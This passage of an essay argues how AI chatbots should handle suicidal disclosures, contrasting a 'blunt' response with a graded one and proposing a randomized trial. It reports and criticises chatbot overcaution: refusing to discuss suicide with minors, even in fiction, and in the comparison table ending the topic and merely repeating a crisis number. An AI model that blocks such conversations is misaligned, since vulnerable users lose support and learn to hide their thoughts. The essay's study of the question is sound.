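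The chatbot should explain this at the start in words a teenager will understand. Before involving an adult, it should ask the teenager which one and offer to help the teenager tell them. Teenagers whose therapists had asked permission or helped them tell their parents often said it made them more open afterwards, though a chatbot may not have the same effect. When a parent is the source of the danger, the alert should go to someone else, such as a school counsellor or a child protection service.

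Refusing to discuss suicide with minors seems the wrong way to protect them. Freedenthal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and still ask a frightened 15-year-old what has happened.

### One disclosure, two responses

Suppose a 45-year-old man writes to a chatbot late at night that he often thinks about killing himself. He has told nobody else, has no plan and doesn't intend to do anything tonight. The Nightline Association, which supports student-run helplines in Britain, notes that helplines rarely break confidentiality over suicidal thoughts when there is no immediate risk. The table compares a blunt response with a graded one that combines the choices above.

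| What happens | Blunt response | Graded response |
|---|---|---|
| He opens the chatbot | It shows a link to a long privacy policy | It explains who can read his messages, and that it alerts someone only if an attempt seems to be under way or about to begin |
| He mentions suicidal thoughts | It gives a crisis number and says it can't discuss the subject | It thanks him for saying so, gives the number and asks whether he is thinking of acting tonight |
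| He says he isn't, and won't ring anyone | It repeats the number | It accepts this and asks what makes ringing someone hard |
| He says his wife has enough to worry about | It repeats the number again | It asks whether there is anyone else, and helps him write two lines to his brother, which he can send or not |
| He changes the subject | It carries on as if nothing had happened | It follows him, and before he leaves asks whether he is still safe and what he will do if the thoughts get worse |

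He learns from the blunt response that the word "suicide" ends the conversation, so next time he may write that he is tired instead. He still doesn't know whether anyone has read his message, and he may suspect that the chatbot has reported him.

From the graded response, he learns that he can describe these thoughts without anyone coming to the door. The drawback is that he also learns where the limit is, so if he ever makes a plan, he will know which answer could lead to an alert, and he may lie. But he will also have a phone number he has turned down only once, a draft message to his brother, and a listener that has already asked him the question directly.

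If he had said he meant to act that night, the response should have become much firmer. Whiteside suggests opening with "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", then connecting the person to a crisis line and offering steps to lower their distress while they talk. The chatbot could encourage him to wake his wife. It would bring in someone else, and tell him so, only if he refused everything and seemed about to act.

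### How to test it

A trial could recruit adults who already use a chatbot for emotional support and randomly assign them to one of three versions. One would give the blunt response, one the graded response without alerts, and one the graded response with alerts under the published rule. Everyone would get crisis numbers and an accurate description of their version. The trial would have to include people with suicidal thoughts, and an independent board would have to be able to stop it if one version proved dangerous.

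To measure disclosure, the researchers would also give everyone a separate confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. They could then calculate what share of the people who reported such thoughts on the questionnaire had also told the chatbot. Some people would hide their thoughts from both, but random assignment should make them about equally common in each group at the start. Software could count the disclosures and report only totals, because having researchers read the conversations would introduce the human observation whose effect they wanted to measure.

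Help received means actual contact with a professional, a helpline or someone the person trusts. A referral isn't enough, because many people don't follow it up. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* summarises a study in which only 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom an American crisis line referred to mental health care went on to use it. The Dutch trial shows that intending to seek help isn't enough either. The researchers should ask participants again after three months and after a year, and check their health records with their consent.

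Harm would include suicide attempts, unwanted visits from the police, forced hospital stays, violence or job loss after an alert, and growing dependence on the chatbot. The analysis should count everyone in the group they started in, including those who stopped using the chatbot, because the alerts may have caused them to stop.

Measuring disclosure would take far fewer people than measuring attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual level of significance, the number needed in each group is roughly:

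*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A trial comparing how often people disclose suicidal thoughts to two versions of an AI would need about 380 people with such thoughts in each group, if 60% told one version and 50% told the other. A trial comparing suicide attempts would need about 5,300 in each group, if 4% attempted suicide during the year with one version and 3% with the other. A university could run the first trial, but the second would probably need the cooperation of a company such as OpenAI.

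Before the study starts, the researchers should decide how they will weigh disclosure, help received and harm against each other. If alerts reduced disclosure slightly but more people got help and harm did not increase, the alerts would be worth keeping. If people disclosed just as much but the police visited more of them and the number who got help did not rise, the company should switch the alerts off.
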